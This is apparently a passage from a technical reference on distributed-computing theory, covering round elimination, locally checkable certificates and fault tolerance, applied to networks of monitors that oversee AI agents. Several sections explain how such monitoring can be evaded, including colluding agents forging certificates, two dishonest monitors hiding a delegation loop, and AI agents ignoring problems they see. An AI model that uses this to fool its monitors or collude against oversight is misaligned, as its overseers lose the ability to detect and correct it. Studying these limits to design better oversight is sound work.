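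Agreeing on a verdict, "harmful" or "harmless", is similar. As in the earlier consensus example, at least one monitor must have started with the chosen verdict. Take two monitors at distance D, and let the number of rounds r be less than D/2. Every monitor within r links of the first starts with "harmful", and all the others start with "harmless". After r rounds, the first has seen only "harmful" and has to choose it, because every monitor could have started with that verdict. The second has to choose "harmless" for the same reason. Letting monitors make random choices doesn't help. If they get unanimous cases right 99% of the time, these two disagree at least 98% of the time.

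Telling every monitor about an alarm can take D rounds, because after D − 1 rounds the most distant monitor has the same view with or without the alarm. No task needs more than order D rounds, since by then information about the whole network can reach every monitor.

Approximate answers can take fewer rounds. *Locality, Not Spectral Mixing, Governs Direct Propagation in Distributed Offline Dynamic Programming* (Shihab, 2026) studies machines that jointly estimate future rewards, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each further step. With γ = 0.5 and an allowed error of 0.01, its bounds imply that the machines need at least five rounds on any network with a diameter of five or more, and that eight rounds are enough on a network of any size. A risk score that gave less weight to harm further down a chain of agents would have the same structure, although nobody appears to have applied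 the result this way.

### Round elimination

Linial's argument turns a program into one with a smaller view that outputs sets of possible answers. For about 25 years it was applied to only one problem, but researchers have since developed it into a general method called round elimination. Hirvonen and Suomela (2023) state the principle in *Distributed Algorithms 2020*: if T rounds solve a problem, T − 1 rounds solve a related one. If the problem left after T such steps is impossible to solve without communication, the original problem needs more than T rounds.

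Suomela (2020) demonstrates the method on a problem called sinkless orientation. For monitors, the problem is to give each link a direction, showing which monitor escalates problems to the other, so that every monitor with at least three links can escalate to at least one neighbour. In the basic case, every monitor has three neighbours, no loops nearby and no identifier.

Suppose a program chooses each link's direction from a view centred on that link. A monitor with a slightly smaller view, centred on itself, can't run the program because part of each link's view is missing, but it can list the directions the program might choose for each of its links. The missing parts lie in three separate branches of the network. If each of the three links could point inwards, some network would combine the branches that make them do so, and the monitor would have nobody to escalate to. At least one link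 must therefore be certain to point outwards. No link can be certain to point outwards from both ends, so the monitors can use the smaller view to solve a new problem, in which every monitor claims one of its links and no two monitors claim the same link.

The next step shrinks the view again, centres it on a link, and lists which of the two monitors might claim that link. They can't both be possible claimants, because their missing surroundings are also separate and could occur together. Every monitor still has at least one link that it might claim, so pointing each link away from its possible claimant solves the original problem with a smaller view. Repeating the two steps would eventually leave a program with no view at all, and such a program can't direct the links correctly. No program can therefore succeed at a monitor whose view looks like the middle of an endless tree. In a finite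 tree with three links per node, the ends can be order log n links from the middle, so the monitors need at least order log n rounds.

When nodes have identifiers or can flip coins, the argument must allow for a small probability of failure, which grows at every step. Balliu, d'Amore and Olivetti (2026), in *Distributed Lower Bounds via Automatic Self-Reduction*, show that each step raises it from p to about p^(1/(Δ + 1)). With three neighbours, and ignoring constants, a failure rate of one in a million becomes about 3% after one step and 42% after two. The argument therefore stops working after order log log n steps, which gives a bound of order log log n rounds for randomised nodes. A separate theorem raises the bound to order log n for deterministic nodes. Suomela cites algorithms that match both bounds.

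The method also settled a long-standing question about maximal matching, the pairing task from the previous section, and maximal independent sets. In the latter, some monitors become leads, no two leads are neighbours, and every other monitor has a lead next to it. Balliu, Brandt and colleagues (2019), in *Lower bounds for maximal matchings and maximal independent sets*, constructed a sequence of slightly easier and easier versions of maximal matching that remains unsolvable without communication for order Δ steps. They proved that no randomised algorithm solves either problem in a number of rounds that grows more slowly than

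Δ + log log n / log log log n,

and that the corresponding limit for deterministic algorithms is Δ + log n / log log n. Known algorithms take order Δ + log* n rounds, so their dependence on Δ is the best possible when n is very large compared with Δ.

In a market where buyers deal only with sellers, a simple procedure is therefore close to optimal. Each unpaired buyer's monitor proposes to its contacts one after another, and each seller's monitor accepts the first proposal it receives.

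Later work strengthened the bounds in terms of n. According to Coupette and Lenzen, a 2010 paper claimed a lower bound of order √log n for vertex cover and related problems in networks with enough links, but other researchers refuted the proof in 2016. Khoury and Schild proved a bound of that size for maximal matching in *Round Elimination via Self-Reduction* (2025). In September 2026, Balliu, d'Amore and Olivetti showed that Khoury and Schild's technique is a special case of round elimination and extended it to further problems. These bounds hold even when nodes share randomness.

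### Faster algorithms in 2026

A recent advance in the opposite direction concerns the Lovász local lemma. The lemma covers settings where every monitor makes random choices and each possible local failure depends on only a few of them. If each failure has probability at most p and shares choices with at most d other failures, and e·p·(d + 1) ≤ 1, where e is about 2.718, then some combination of choices avoids every failure. The lemma doesn't provide a way to find that combination.

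Flin, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) show in *LOCAL LLL in poly(log log n) Rounds* that randomised nodes can find one in a number of rounds bounded by a fixed power of log log n, if p·d^1000 < 1. The best previous general algorithm took order log n rounds, and the lower bound is of order log log n. The AI models GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 proved the result with essentially no human advice.

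The proof writes the failure probability as d^(−λ) and repeatedly replaces the problem with a new one in which λ becomes λ²/700. Starting at 1,000, λ grows to about 1,429, then 2,915, then 12,143. Failures soon become so unlikely that a single random draw avoids all of them. The nodes then work backwards through the sequence of problems. At each stage they erase and remake the choices near any failure, or near any event that the erasing could make likely.

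This result provides the boosting that the alarm rule lacks, because nodes can find and repair mistakes in a construction task when those mistakes are visible nearby. Flin and colleagues use it to turn algorithms with a small enough failure rate at each node into algorithms that almost always succeed everywhere.

The theorem's constants are too large for any plausible network of monitors. One application divides nodes into k groups so that every node belongs to each group or has a neighbour in it. For monitors, the groups could be shifts, so that every monitor is always either on duty or linked to one that is. The theorem requires k to be at most δ/(2001 ln Δ), where δ and Δ are the smallest and largest numbers of links at any node. If all monitors have equally many links, even two shifts require about 43,000 links each. The paper deliberately leaves its constants unoptimised, and substantial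 improvements are known.

### A million agents with ten contacts each

These bounds describe growth in the worst case, and a real network of agents may be quite different. In a random network where every agent has ten contacts, an agent has 10 others at distance 1, about 10 × 9 at distance 2, and about 10 × 9^(r − 1) at distance r, until the branches start to overlap. With a million agents, the typical distance between two agents is about log 1,000,000 / log 9, or 6.3 links. The table allows for overlaps and assumes that each monitor keeps a 10,000-word record.

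| Radius | Agents in view | Share of the network | Words for each monitor to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.001% | 110,000 |
| 2 | 101 | 0.01% | 1 million |
| 3 | 910 | 0.09% | 9 million |
| 4 | 8,200 | 0.8% | 82 million |
| 5 | 71,000 | 7% | 710 million |
| 6 | 485,000 | 49% | 4.9 billion |
| 7 | 997,000 | 99.7% | 10 billion |

Information can reach every monitor within eight rounds, so the diameter bound hardly matters here. If each monitor keeps forwarding the lowest identifier it has seen, they can elect a leader in at most eight rounds, and each message needs only 20 bits.

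For colouring and matching, local algorithms are no longer faster than gathering information about the entire network. The proposal procedure takes up to 20 rounds with ten contacts, including replies, while gathering takes eight. Local algorithms are still worth using because their messages are tiny.

The vertex cover bound hardly restricts the monitors in this network. The million agents have five million links and each monitor covers ten of them, so the smallest cover contains at least 500,000 monitors. Selecting all million monitors therefore gives a cover at most twice the smallest size, and it takes no communication. *No Sublogarithmic-time Approximation Scheme for Bipartite Vertex Cover* (2012) points out that the networks of Kuhn and colleagues cannot have a fixed limit on the number of links per node. Their bound would matter more in a market with large brokers, although brokers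 also shorten the distances between agents.

The impossibility results for detection weaken too. With radius 8, the monitors could check any property of this network, including whether a chain of handovers has closed into a loop. This assumes they can exchange messages along every link between agents, not only the links the task followed.

Reading then becomes the main obstacle, because a monitor built on a language model would have to read nine million words at radius 3 and almost five billion at radius 6. Bandwidth is also a constraint. Shihab proves that if each link in a chain of L links carries B bits per round, moving m independent bits along the chain takes at least order L or m/B rounds, whichever is larger. The CONGEST model, a version of the LOCAL model, limits each message to about log n bits. *Locally Checkable Labelings with Small Messages* (Balliu, Censor-Hillel and colleagues,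 2021) reports that finding the smallest vertex cover in that model can take order n² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With messages of unlimited size, it never takes more than order D rounds.

Gathering everything also conflicts with the reasons for splitting oversight among companies. At radius 6, about 485,000 other monitors would receive a copy of each company's records.

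## Theorems: checking with certificates

Monitors with a small radius can check much more if each node carries a certificate, which is a few extra bits about what lies beyond its view. Neighbouring monitors exchange certificates, and each monitor tests whether its own certificate agrees with its record and with its neighbours' certificates. The monitors don't need to trust whoever wrote the certificates.

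### Hop counts in the delegation chain

In the chain of twelve agents, let each certificate state how many handovers remain before the end. Agent 12 has the count 0, agent 11 has 1, and so on back to agent 1, which has 11. Every monitor applies the same rule:

- If its agent handed the task to nobody, the count must be 0.
- If its agent handed the task on, the count must be one more than the recipient's.

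In the chain, all monitors stay silent. Now suppose the chain has closed into a loop and someone has chosen the counts to hide this. Every agent has a recipient, so every agent's count must be one more than its recipient's. But some agent has the lowest count in the loop, and its recipient's count can't be lower, so that agent's monitor raises an alarm. The argument works for any choice of counts and for loops of any length, so radius 1 is enough. Feuilloley traces the method to Yehuda Afek, Shay Kutten and Moti Yung, who worked on systems that recover from faults by themselves.

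Twelve agents need four-bit counts, and a million agents need 20-bit counts. Shortening the counts breaks the scheme. If each certificate held only the remainder after dividing the count by 3, a loop of twelve agents could carry the remainders 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and so on, and every monitor would accept them.

A running total solves the spending problem from the earlier section in the same way. Each agent's certificate gives the total spent by that agent and all later agents. Each monitor checks that this total equals its own agent's spending plus the total in the recipient's certificate. The first agent's monitor also compares its total with the customer's limit.

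### Locally checkable proofs

The general definition comes from Göös and Suomela. A property has locally checkable proofs of size s(n) if there is a check with a fixed radius that meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** in every good network of n nodes, some assignment of certificates, each at most s(n) bits long, makes every monitor stay silent.
- **Soundness:** in every bad network, at least one monitor raises an alarm, whatever the certificates are.

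The size of a scheme is the length of its longest certificate, as a function of n. Papers on the subject usually attribute the certificates to a prover, an imaginary party that sees the whole network and has unlimited computing power. *A Meta-Theorem for Distributed Certification* (2021) calls it a "non-trustable oracle". The prover helps the monitors when the network is good and tries to deceive them when it is bad.

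Korman, Kutten and Peleg introduced the idea in 2005 as proof-labelling schemes. Their monitors have radius 1 and see only their neighbours' certificates, not their identifiers or records. To check that all agents follow the same instruction, these monitors therefore need certificates that repeat the instruction, whereas Göös and Suomela's can compare the instructions directly. *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (2026) notes that seeing neighbours' identifiers doesn't change the order of growth of certificate size once certificates reach order log n bits, which is enough to hold an identifier.

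### Certificates of zero or one bit

Göös and Suomela sorted properties by the size of certificate they need. They found that many classical properties need 0 bits, a constant number of bits, order log n bits, or a number of bits that grows like a power of n.

Maximal matching, in which agents pair up until no two neighbours both lack a partner, needs 0 bits because monitors can check it unaided. In a market where buyers deal only with sellers, one bit is enough to check whether a matching has as many pairs as possible. The prover marks one agent from each pair so that every link in the market has a marked agent on at least one end. This marking proves that no other matching has more pairs, because each pair in that matching would need a marked agent of its own. A theorem by Dénes Kőnig shows that such a marking exists whenever the matching is as large as possible.

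One bit also proves that a network is bipartite, as an earlier section noted. It can also prove that nothing from a confidential project can reach a group of contractors, however many agents pass it on. The certificate marks every agent that the project's data could have reached. Monitors check that the project's own agents have the mark, that the contractors don't, and that no marked agent sends data to an unmarked one. Any route from the project to the contractors would start at a marked agent and end at an unmarked one, so at least one link along it would go from a marked agent to an unmarked one and fail the check. This is Göös and Suomela's scheme for "unreachability", applied to groups instead of single nodes. It covers only links that the monitors know about.

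### Spanning trees and order log n bits

Most useful schemes rely on a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all nodes without forming a loop. Each certificate names one node as the root, names the node's parent in the tree, and gives the node's distance from the root. Monitors check that:

- neighbours name the same root
- a node at distance 0 has the root's identifier
- every other node has its parent as a neighbour, at a distance one lower.

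Following parents from any node lowers the distance at every step, so the route can't loop and must end at distance 0. Only one node has the root's identifier, so all routes end there. With a million nodes, the three numbers take about 60 bits.

The root can be any node whose existence someone wants to prove. An earlier section showed that monitors can't confirm by themselves that at least one agent in the network has a human contact. If the tree is rooted at such an agent, its monitor confirms the contact, and all the other monitors know from the tree that the agent exists. The tree can also be used to count the nodes. Each node adds the size of its branch to its certificate, and this size must equal one plus the sizes of its children's branches. The root's branch size is then n, the number of nodes in the network. This brings each certificate to about 80 bits.

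The prover can show that there is at most one coordinator without using a tree, by putting the coordinator's name in every certificate. Neighbouring monitors compare names, and a coordinator's monitor raises an alarm if the name isn't its agent's. If there were two coordinators, each could find its own name only if the certificates differed somewhere between them, and two neighbours would notice the difference. In a grid, the certificates don't have to reveal who the coordinator is. *Proving there is a leader without naming it* (2025) uses each node's distance from the coordinator instead, which takes order log D bits for diameter D, or about 11 bits for a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 nodes.

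Schemes with shorter certificates are rare. *On the Power of Alternating Local Certification with Constant-Size Certificates* (2026) attributes this to the spanning tree. Korman, Kutten and Peleg proved that certifying a spanning tree requires certificates of order log n bits.

### Why order log n bits are necessary

Göös and Suomela proved a bound of this kind by cutting accepted rings and joining the pieces. Suppose a scheme with radius r and s-bit certificates proves that a ring has an odd number of nodes. They then construct an even ring that every monitor accepts.

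Let n be a large odd number. For each a from 1 to n and each b from n + 1 to 2n, build a ring R(a, b) of n nodes out of two strings. One string starts at node a and the other at node b, and the rest of each string's identifiers depend only on its starting node. Strings with different starting nodes share no identifiers. A link from a to b and a link between the far ends close the ring. Since n is odd, there are certificates that all the ring's monitors accept.

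A ring's code is the list of certificates held by the 2r + 1 nodes on each side of the link between a and b. It has (4r + 2)s bits. If s is below log n / (12r + 6), there are fewer than n^(1/3) possible codes for the n² rings, so more than n^(5/3) rings share a code. Among these rings, b takes at most n values, and each occurs with at least n^(2/3) values of a on average. Each b therefore occurs with at least about n^(4/3)/2 pairs of values of a on average, or n^(7/3)/2 in total. Only about n²/2 different pairs exist, so some pair a₁ and a₂ occurs with two different values b₁ and b₂. The four rings R(a₁, b₁), R(a₁, b₂), R(a₂, b₁) and R(a₂, b₂) therefore have the same code.

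Take R(a₁, b₁) and R(a₂, b₂) with their certificates, cut the link between a and b in each, and link b₁ to a₂ and b₂ to a₁. This gives a single ring of 2n nodes. A monitor near the new link between b₁ and a₂ has the same view as in R(a₂, b₁), because the identifiers and the code match. Near the other new link, the views match those in R(a₁, b₂). All other monitors keep their original views. Every monitor stays silent even though 2n is even, so the scheme is unsound. Certificates must therefore have at least log n / (12r + 6) bits.

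If each of the original rings contains one coordinator, the joined ring contains two, so the bound also applies to proving there is a single coordinator. It applies to a population cap too, because two rings that each just meet a cap of n join into one that exceeds it. Göös and Suomela's method gives the same order for ruling out loops, so hop counts are optimal up to a constant factor. But the constant is weak, and at radius 1 with a million nodes, the proof guarantees only slightly more than one bit.

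Proving that a ring is even takes one bit per node, since the nodes can alternate between two marks. *The local complexity of certifying parity* (2026) extends this contrast to all connected networks, with a scheme that uses three bits per node at radius 2 to prove that the number of nodes is even. Two bits give the node's distance from a root, modulo 3, and the third gives the parity of the number of nodes in its branch. Each node's parent is the neighbour with the lowest identifier among those marked as one step closer to the root. The node's monitor looks two links away to see which neighbours have chosen the node as their parent.

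False marks can make these parent links run in a loop, but this doesn't matter. Each node's third bit must equal one plus the sum of its children's third bits, ignoring multiples of two. If we add up this rule over a loop and all the branches attached to it, every node's bit appears once as its own and once as a child's. The bits cancel, so the number of nodes must be even.

Bousquet and colleagues (2025) proved in *Complexity landscape for local certification* that, on rings whose nodes have no identifiers, any property that can be certified with certificates that grow more slowly than log n can also be certified with certificates of constant size.

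### Properties that need almost a full map

Suppose a company keeps a backup of a network of agents, and a single chain of agents connects the original to the backup. The monitors must confirm that the two have the same structure. If they do, the whole network is an example of a symmetric network, one whose nodes can change places without changing which positions are linked.

The monitors on one side can learn about the other only through the certificates on the chain. Göös and Suomela count about 2^(k²/2)/k! possible structures for a side with k nodes, so telling them apart takes order k² bits. If 2r + 1 consecutive nodes on the chain carry fewer bits than this in total, two different structures must lead to the same certificates there. Joining one of these structures to the other produces a network that isn't symmetric, but every view in it also occurs in a symmetric network, so all monitors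 accept. With a fixed radius, certificates for symmetry therefore need order n² bits.

For colouring, the size of a certificate can depend heavily on which answer it has to prove. Two bits per agent, naming each agent's auditor, are enough to prove that a network needs no more than three auditors. Göös and Suomela show that proving three are not enough takes at least order n²/log n bits per agent in a network of n agents.

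Each half of the construction encodes a set of number pairs, and every valid assignment of three auditors to a half corresponds to one pair from its set. On the order of log n nodes connect the halves and force both assignments to correspond to the same pair, so three auditors are enough exactly when the two sets have a pair in common. Each set can contain any of about n² pairs. Combining a set A with its complement gives a network for which three auditors are not enough. If two different sets A and B led to the same certificates on the connecting nodes, monitors would also accept the networks that combine A with the complement of B and B with the complement of A. In at least one of these networks the two sets have a pair in common, so accepting it would be an error. The certificates on the connecting nodes must therefore total about n² bits.

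### The universal scheme

Certificates of order n² bits are enough to check any property of a network's structure that a computer can decide. The prover gives every node the same map of the whole network, which lists all identifiers and shows which pairs of nodes are linked. Each monitor checks that its neighbours have the same map and that the map shows its own node's links correctly. It then works out from the map whether the network has the property.

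If every monitor accepts, the map must be accurate. The network is connected, so all monitors have the same map, and each has confirmed its own part. Monitors also reject any map that is not connected, because invented nodes could otherwise appear as a separate piece with no links to the real ones. If the property depends on records, the certificate must include them, which makes it larger.

The table shows what these orders of growth mean for a million nodes if the constant factors are ignored.

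| Property to prove | Order of certificate size | Bits per node |
|---|---|---|
| A matching is maximal | 0 | 0 |
| The network is bipartite | 1 | 1 |
| A set of links is a spanning tree | log n | 20 |
| Three colours are not enough | at least n²/log n | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| The network is symmetric | n² | 10¹² |

The last figure is 125 gigabytes for every node. Networks with few links take less space to describe. In the network from the previous section, where each of a million agents has ten contacts, a list of all five million links takes about 25 megabytes. A network operator could store this, but every company would receive a map of everyone else's dealings.

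### Restricted networks

Large certificates are necessary only for some kinds of statement and network. Göös and Suomela show that order log n bits are enough in every connected network for any statement of the form "there are sets of nodes such that ...", if the rest of the statement refers only to individual nodes and links. The prover marks the sets in the certificates. "Three auditors are enough" has this form, and so does "at most three agents have administrator rights", which needs no sets. "Three auditors are not enough" doesn't, because it rules out every possible choice of sets.

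Even such statements need only short certificates on networks that resemble a chain. Pathwidth measures this resemblance. Each node is assigned an interval on a line so that the intervals of linked nodes overlap, and the pathwidth is the largest number of intervals that meet at one point, minus one, in the arrangement that makes this number smallest. A chain has pathwidth 1 and a ring has pathwidth 2. Baterisna and Chang (2025) prove in *Optimal local certification on graphs of bounded pathwidth* that, when the pathwidth has a fixed limit, certificates of order log n bits are enough for any property expressible in monadic second-order logic. The best previous scheme used order log² n bits. In this logic, "for all" and "there is" can range over nodes, links, and sets of either, so it covers both statements about auditors.

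*A tight meta-theorem for LOCAL certification of MSO2 properties* (Cook, Kim and Masařík, 2025) extended the result to networks that resemble a tree. It covers a strict hierarchy in which every agent takes work from one superior, since that network is a tree. It doesn't cover a random network with ten contacts per agent, because the network's treewidth, which measures how far it is from being a tree, grows in proportion to n.

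### Trading radius against size

Monitors with a larger radius can use smaller certificates. In a chain where monitors have radius t, the prover can keep the certificates of two neighbouring nodes out of every t, delete the rest, and spread the remaining bits evenly over the nodes. A monitor in a gap tries every way to fill in the missing certificates and accepts if one works. *Redundancy in Distributed Proofs* (Feuilloley, Fraigniaud and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to reduce certificates by a factor of order t in all trees and grids. *Near-Resolution of the Tradeoff Conjecture in Distributed Proof Labeling Schemes* (Filtser and Fischer, May 2026) proves the same for every network, up to a single logarithmic factor.

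Certificates can shrink more when they are all identical, as in the universal scheme. Each node then needs to hold only a piece of the map, as long as every monitor can find all the pieces within its radius. At radius 3, a monitor in the ten-contact network sees about 910 agents. Each agent would therefore hold about 27 kilobytes of the 25-megabyte map, apart from logarithmic factors, but the monitor would still have to read all 25 megabytes.

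For AI monitoring, it could be more useful to do the reverse and accept larger certificates in return for a smaller radius, since companies may be willing to deal only with the monitors of their direct contacts. Feuilloley, Janoušek and colleagues (2024) show in *Decreasing verification radius in local certification* how to reduce the radius of any scheme by δ. Each node's new certificate contains the links, records and old certificates of all nodes within δ links of it. If nodes have at most Δ links, this makes certificates larger by a factor of about (Δ − 1)^δ, and for some properties a factor of order (Δ − 1)^(δ − 1) is unavoidable. The method doesn't protect privacy, because the new certificates include the records.

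### Questioning the prover

Certificates can be much smaller if the monitors can question the prover. In a model that Kol, Oshman and Saxena introduced in 2018, nodes send random numbers to the prover, which sends a short answer to each node, and neighbours compare the answers. The prover is still untrusted. Their protocol for symmetric networks uses three messages and order log n bits, instead of order n² without interaction:

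1. The prover tells each node which node it changes places with, and provides a spanning tree.
2. The nodes choose a random number.
3. The prover uses this number to compute a short fingerprint of the list of links, before and after the exchange, and adds up the contributions along the tree. The nodes check the sums, and the root compares the two totals.

If the exchange doesn't preserve the links, the two lists differ, and their fingerprints agree for only a small fraction of random numbers. The prover must send the exchange before it learns the random number. Otherwise, it could search through all possible exchanges for one whose fingerprints happened to agree. A two-message protocol exists, but *Compact Distributed Interactive Proofs for the Recognition of Cographs and Distance-Hereditary Graphs* (2020) reports that it uses on the order of n log n bits.

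Naor, Parter and Yogev (2018) generalised the approach in *The Power of Distributed Verifiers in Interactive Proofs*. If a single computer with access to the whole network could check a property in order n steps, the monitors can check it with three messages of order log n bits. Proving that exactly one node is the leader takes a constant number of bits in three messages. For a backup like the one described above, where every node already knows its intended counterpart, five messages and order log log n bits are enough, whereas certificates alone would still need order n² bits. More rounds can reduce the size further. In *Distributed Interactive Proofs for Planarity with Log-Star Communication*, Gil and Parter (2025) check a given drawing of a network for crossings with a constant number of bits per node and order log* n rounds.

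Interaction makes soundness probabilistic, so a bad network has a small chance of passing. Coin tosses help much more here than they did for monitors working without a prover, because the prover carries information between distant parts of the network. But the prover must be available whenever the monitors run a check. Naor and colleagues describe how to remove this requirement. The prover derives the random numbers from its own earlier messages, using a function whose output it can't predict. False proofs then exist, but a prover with limited computing power can't find them.

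### Who would write certificates for AI agents

The operator of a platform that many companies' agents use could issue the certificates. The companies may not trust it to monitor their agents, but soundness means they don't have to trust its certificates. *Local verification of global proofs* (Feuilloley and Hirvonen, 2018) considers an outside operator of this kind and compares private certificates with a single public one that every node can read. A public notice of about 20 bits that names the coordinator is enough to show that a million agents have at most one. A notice proving that at least one agent has a human contact would need order n log n bits, or about 2.5 megabytes for a million agents, so it wouldn't reduce the total number of bits.

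The agents could also write the certificates while they work. For a delegation chain, counting from the start is easier, because nobody knows in advance where the chain will end. The first agent writes 0 and each recipient adds one. Monitors check that each agent's count is one more than its sender's, and that an agent without a sender has 0. In a closed loop, the agent with the lowest count has a sender whose count is too high, so its monitor raises an alarm. The check is only arithmetic, so it doesn't require a language model.

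Agents can write the certificates used to monitor them because the soundness condition covers every possible set of certificates, including those that colluding agents would choose to conceal a loop. Göös and Suomela write that a local verifier "cannot be fooled even by an adversarial entity". They contrast certificates with advice, which is extra information that nodes have to accept as correct.

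A sound scheme can still raise false alarms. Completeness means only that acceptable certificates exist for a good network, and an agent that miscounts or wants to cause trouble can write certificates that fail the check. An operator would need a way to tell bad certificates from bad states. The guarantee also assumes that monitors are honest, that their records are correct, and that each node shows the same certificate to all its neighbours.

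Some certificates are also much harder to write than others. An agent can compute its hop count from one number that it receives with the task. Building a spanning tree takes on the order of D rounds, which is at most about eight in the ten-contact network. Proving that three auditors are not enough would require solving a problem with no known fast method, and the monitors would have to check the answer against a map of the network.

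### Monitoring goals and their certificates

None of these papers is about AI agents, and the table's pairing of monitoring goals with graph properties is original to this reference. The sizes in brackets are for the schemes described above with a million agents. The network is connected. A "hidden link" means an indirect route through recorded contacts, because no certificate can reveal a channel that is missing from the monitors' records.

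| Monitoring goal | Graph property | Checkable without help? | Certificate per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours must not have conflicting roles | The roles are a valid colouring | Yes, at radius 1 | None |
| Delegation must not run in a loop | The handovers form a chain that ends | No | Order log n (20 bits) |
| There must not be two coordinators | At most one node has the coordinator's mark | No | Order log n (20 bits) |
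| The population must not exceed a cap | n is at most a number that every monitor knows | No | Order log n (80 bits) |
| No hidden link may carry data from one group to another | No directed route leads from the first group to the second | No | 1 bit |

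## Theorems: when certificates are corrupted or monitors fail

Soundness protects monitors against every set of certificates, but only if each monitor runs, reports honestly and stays synchronized with the others. Completeness also requires the certificates of a good network to arrive intact. Researchers have studied what happens when each condition fails, in some cases only in 2026. None of this work concerns AI agents, so applying it to them is again an inference.

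### Altered certificates

Suppose each certificate in the chain of twelve agents counts the handovers so far, from 0 at agent 1 to 11 at agent 12. If someone changes agent 6's count from 5 to 9, agent 6's monitor raises an alarm because 9 is not one more than agent 5's count of 4, and agent 7's monitor raises one because its own agent's count of 6 is not one more than 9. Both alarms are false, since nothing is wrong with the chain. Altered certificates can do no harm beyond false alarms, because soundness still prevents them from hiding a closed loop.

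*Distributed Local Verification using Proofs with(out) Errors* (Garncarek, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2026) studies how monitors can tolerate altered certificates. An adversary may alter at most i certificates within 2i + 1 links of each node, and every monitor in a good network must still stay silent. With i = 1, altered certificates in a chain must be at least seven links apart, so a chain of a million agents could contain about 143,000 altered certificates.

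Each monitor has radius 2i + 1 and looks for a repair. A repair changes at most i certificates in the monitor's view so that every node within 2i links of it passes the original check. If the monitor finds a repair, it stays silent. In the example, the monitor of agent 6 sees the counts 2, 3, 4, 9, 6, 7 and 8, and replacing the 9 with a 5 repairs them. A good network always has a repair, because undoing the adversary's changes is one.

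The danger in a bad network is that every monitor finds a repair but the repairs contradict each other. Garncarek and colleagues prove that neighbours' repairs must agree for three properties: the existence of a loop, the absence of loops, and bipartiteness. Bipartiteness is the simplest case, because neighbours must carry opposite marks. When a route of 2i + 2 nodes runs through two neighbouring monitors and lies within both views, the monitors' repairs together change at most 2i marks, so at least one node on the route keeps its mark in both. The marks alternate, so this one mark determines all the others, and the two repairs agree. So if every monitor found a repair, the repaired certificates would fit together and pass the original check, which soundness rules out in a bad network. There is no general theorem for other properties.

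Radius i is not enough for any of the three, even if certificates can be any size and the adversary alters only i of them in the whole network. A short version of the argument, for i = 1, uses the two chains from the earlier proof about loops. Chain A runs from agent 1 to agent 12, and chain B runs from agent 7 through agents 12 and 1 to agent 6. In the closed loop, agents 4 to 9 get their certificates from chain A, and the other six get theirs from chain B. At radius 1, each monitor sees links that match its own chain and at most one certificate from the other. It can't rule out being in that chain with one altered certificate, so it must not raise an alarm, and the loop goes undetected. The paper leaves open whether a radius between i and 2i + 1 could be enough.

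The larger radius adds few agents to each monitor's view in a chain but many in a well-connected network. In the ten-contact network, a monitor would have to see about 910 agents to tolerate one altered certificate, and almost the whole network to tolerate three.

*Short Graph Sketches Suffice for Error-resilient Leader Verification in CONGEST* (Garncarek, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2026), from the same group in July, reduces the communication monitors need to confirm that a network without loops has exactly one leader. A full view takes up to order Δ^(2i + 1) log n bits, where Δ is the largest number of links at any node. The paper replaces it with a summary of order i² log n bits, which the nodes can compute in order i² rounds of small messages. With a million nodes, ten links each and one altered certificate (i = 1), this means about 20 bits instead of 20,000, ignoring constants. According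 to the paper, errors are to be expected because AI systems or randomised algorithms may generate the certificates.

### Crashed monitors

A crashed monitor stops sending messages. When rounds run in step, its neighbours notice the silence and can report it. A monitor that crashes partway through a round is harder to handle, because some of its last messages arrive and others don't.

Suppose six monitors form a ring, and monitor 1 crashes in the first round after sending its record to monitor 6 but not to monitor 2. The record then passes through monitors 5 and 4 and reaches monitor 3 in round 4. Monitor 2 is next to monitor 3 but does not yet have the record. If the two run the same program on what each has seen, they may make incompatible choices, such as picking the same auditor. *Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures* (Ghinea, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) points out that this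 invalidates the usual equivalence between rounds and radius.

They ask how many rounds surviving nodes need to build views of radius R that agree with their neighbours' views. In rings and in networks without loops, order R rounds are enough, however many nodes crash. If every node has at most Δ links, with Δ at least 3, order (Δ − 1)^R rounds are enough. If the nodes also know that at most f of them will crash, order ΔRf rounds are also enough.

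A hub can make the problem much worse. Suppose 1,000 monitors form a ring, and each also has a link to a broker's monitor. If no monitor crashes, every monitor has a complete view of radius 3 after three rounds. If the broker's monitor may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee consistent views of that radius in fewer than about 500 rounds. Its last messages may reach only some of the monitors, which can then resolve the difference only by passing messages around the ring. This suggests that relying on a broker's monitor as a central observer would be risky.

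Many construction tasks avoid this slowdown. A locally checkable labelling that takes order log* n rounds without crashes, such as three-colouring a ring, still takes order log* n rounds however many monitors crash. Tolerating crashes adds only one round to sinkless orientation, the escalation task from an earlier section. But a monitor may escalate to a neighbour that has crashed, so an operator would probably want a stronger guarantee. Ghinea and colleagues also construct a task that does slow down sharply, from order log n rounds without crashes to order n rounds with them.

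### Dishonest monitors

A dishonest monitor keeps sending messages, unlike a crashed one, so its neighbours may not notice anything wrong. The standard model assumes there are no dishonest monitors, and a small example shows how much depends on that assumption.

Suppose a loop of n agents carries the hop counts 0 to n − 1. Each agent hands the task to the agent with the next count, and agent n − 1 hands it back to agent 0. Under the strictest check, the monitors at both ends of every handover confirm that the count rises by one. Only the monitors of agents n − 1 and 0, which are neighbours, see it drop from n − 1 to 0. If both fail to report it, the loop goes undetected, however many agents it has. The failure needn't be malicious, since later experiments show that AI agents sometimes ignore problems they see.

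If the two monitors also lie, no radius is large enough and no certificates help. Both can deny the handover between them, so that agent 0 appears to start a chain and agent n − 1 appears to end it. Every other monitor then receives exactly the messages it would receive in a real chain, where it must stay silent. A single liar would fail, because the honest monitor at the other end of the handover would still see the break.

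Some schemes guarantee more alarms when more is wrong. *Error-Sensitive Proof-Labeling Schemes* (2017) defines a scheme as error-sensitive if the number of monitors that raise an alarm is at least proportional to the number of node labels that must change to make the state good. If each agent's label names the recipient of its handover, 1,000 separate loops would produce on the order of 1,000 alarms under such a scheme. But changing one label turns a single loop of any length into a chain, so two silent monitors could still be enough to hide it.

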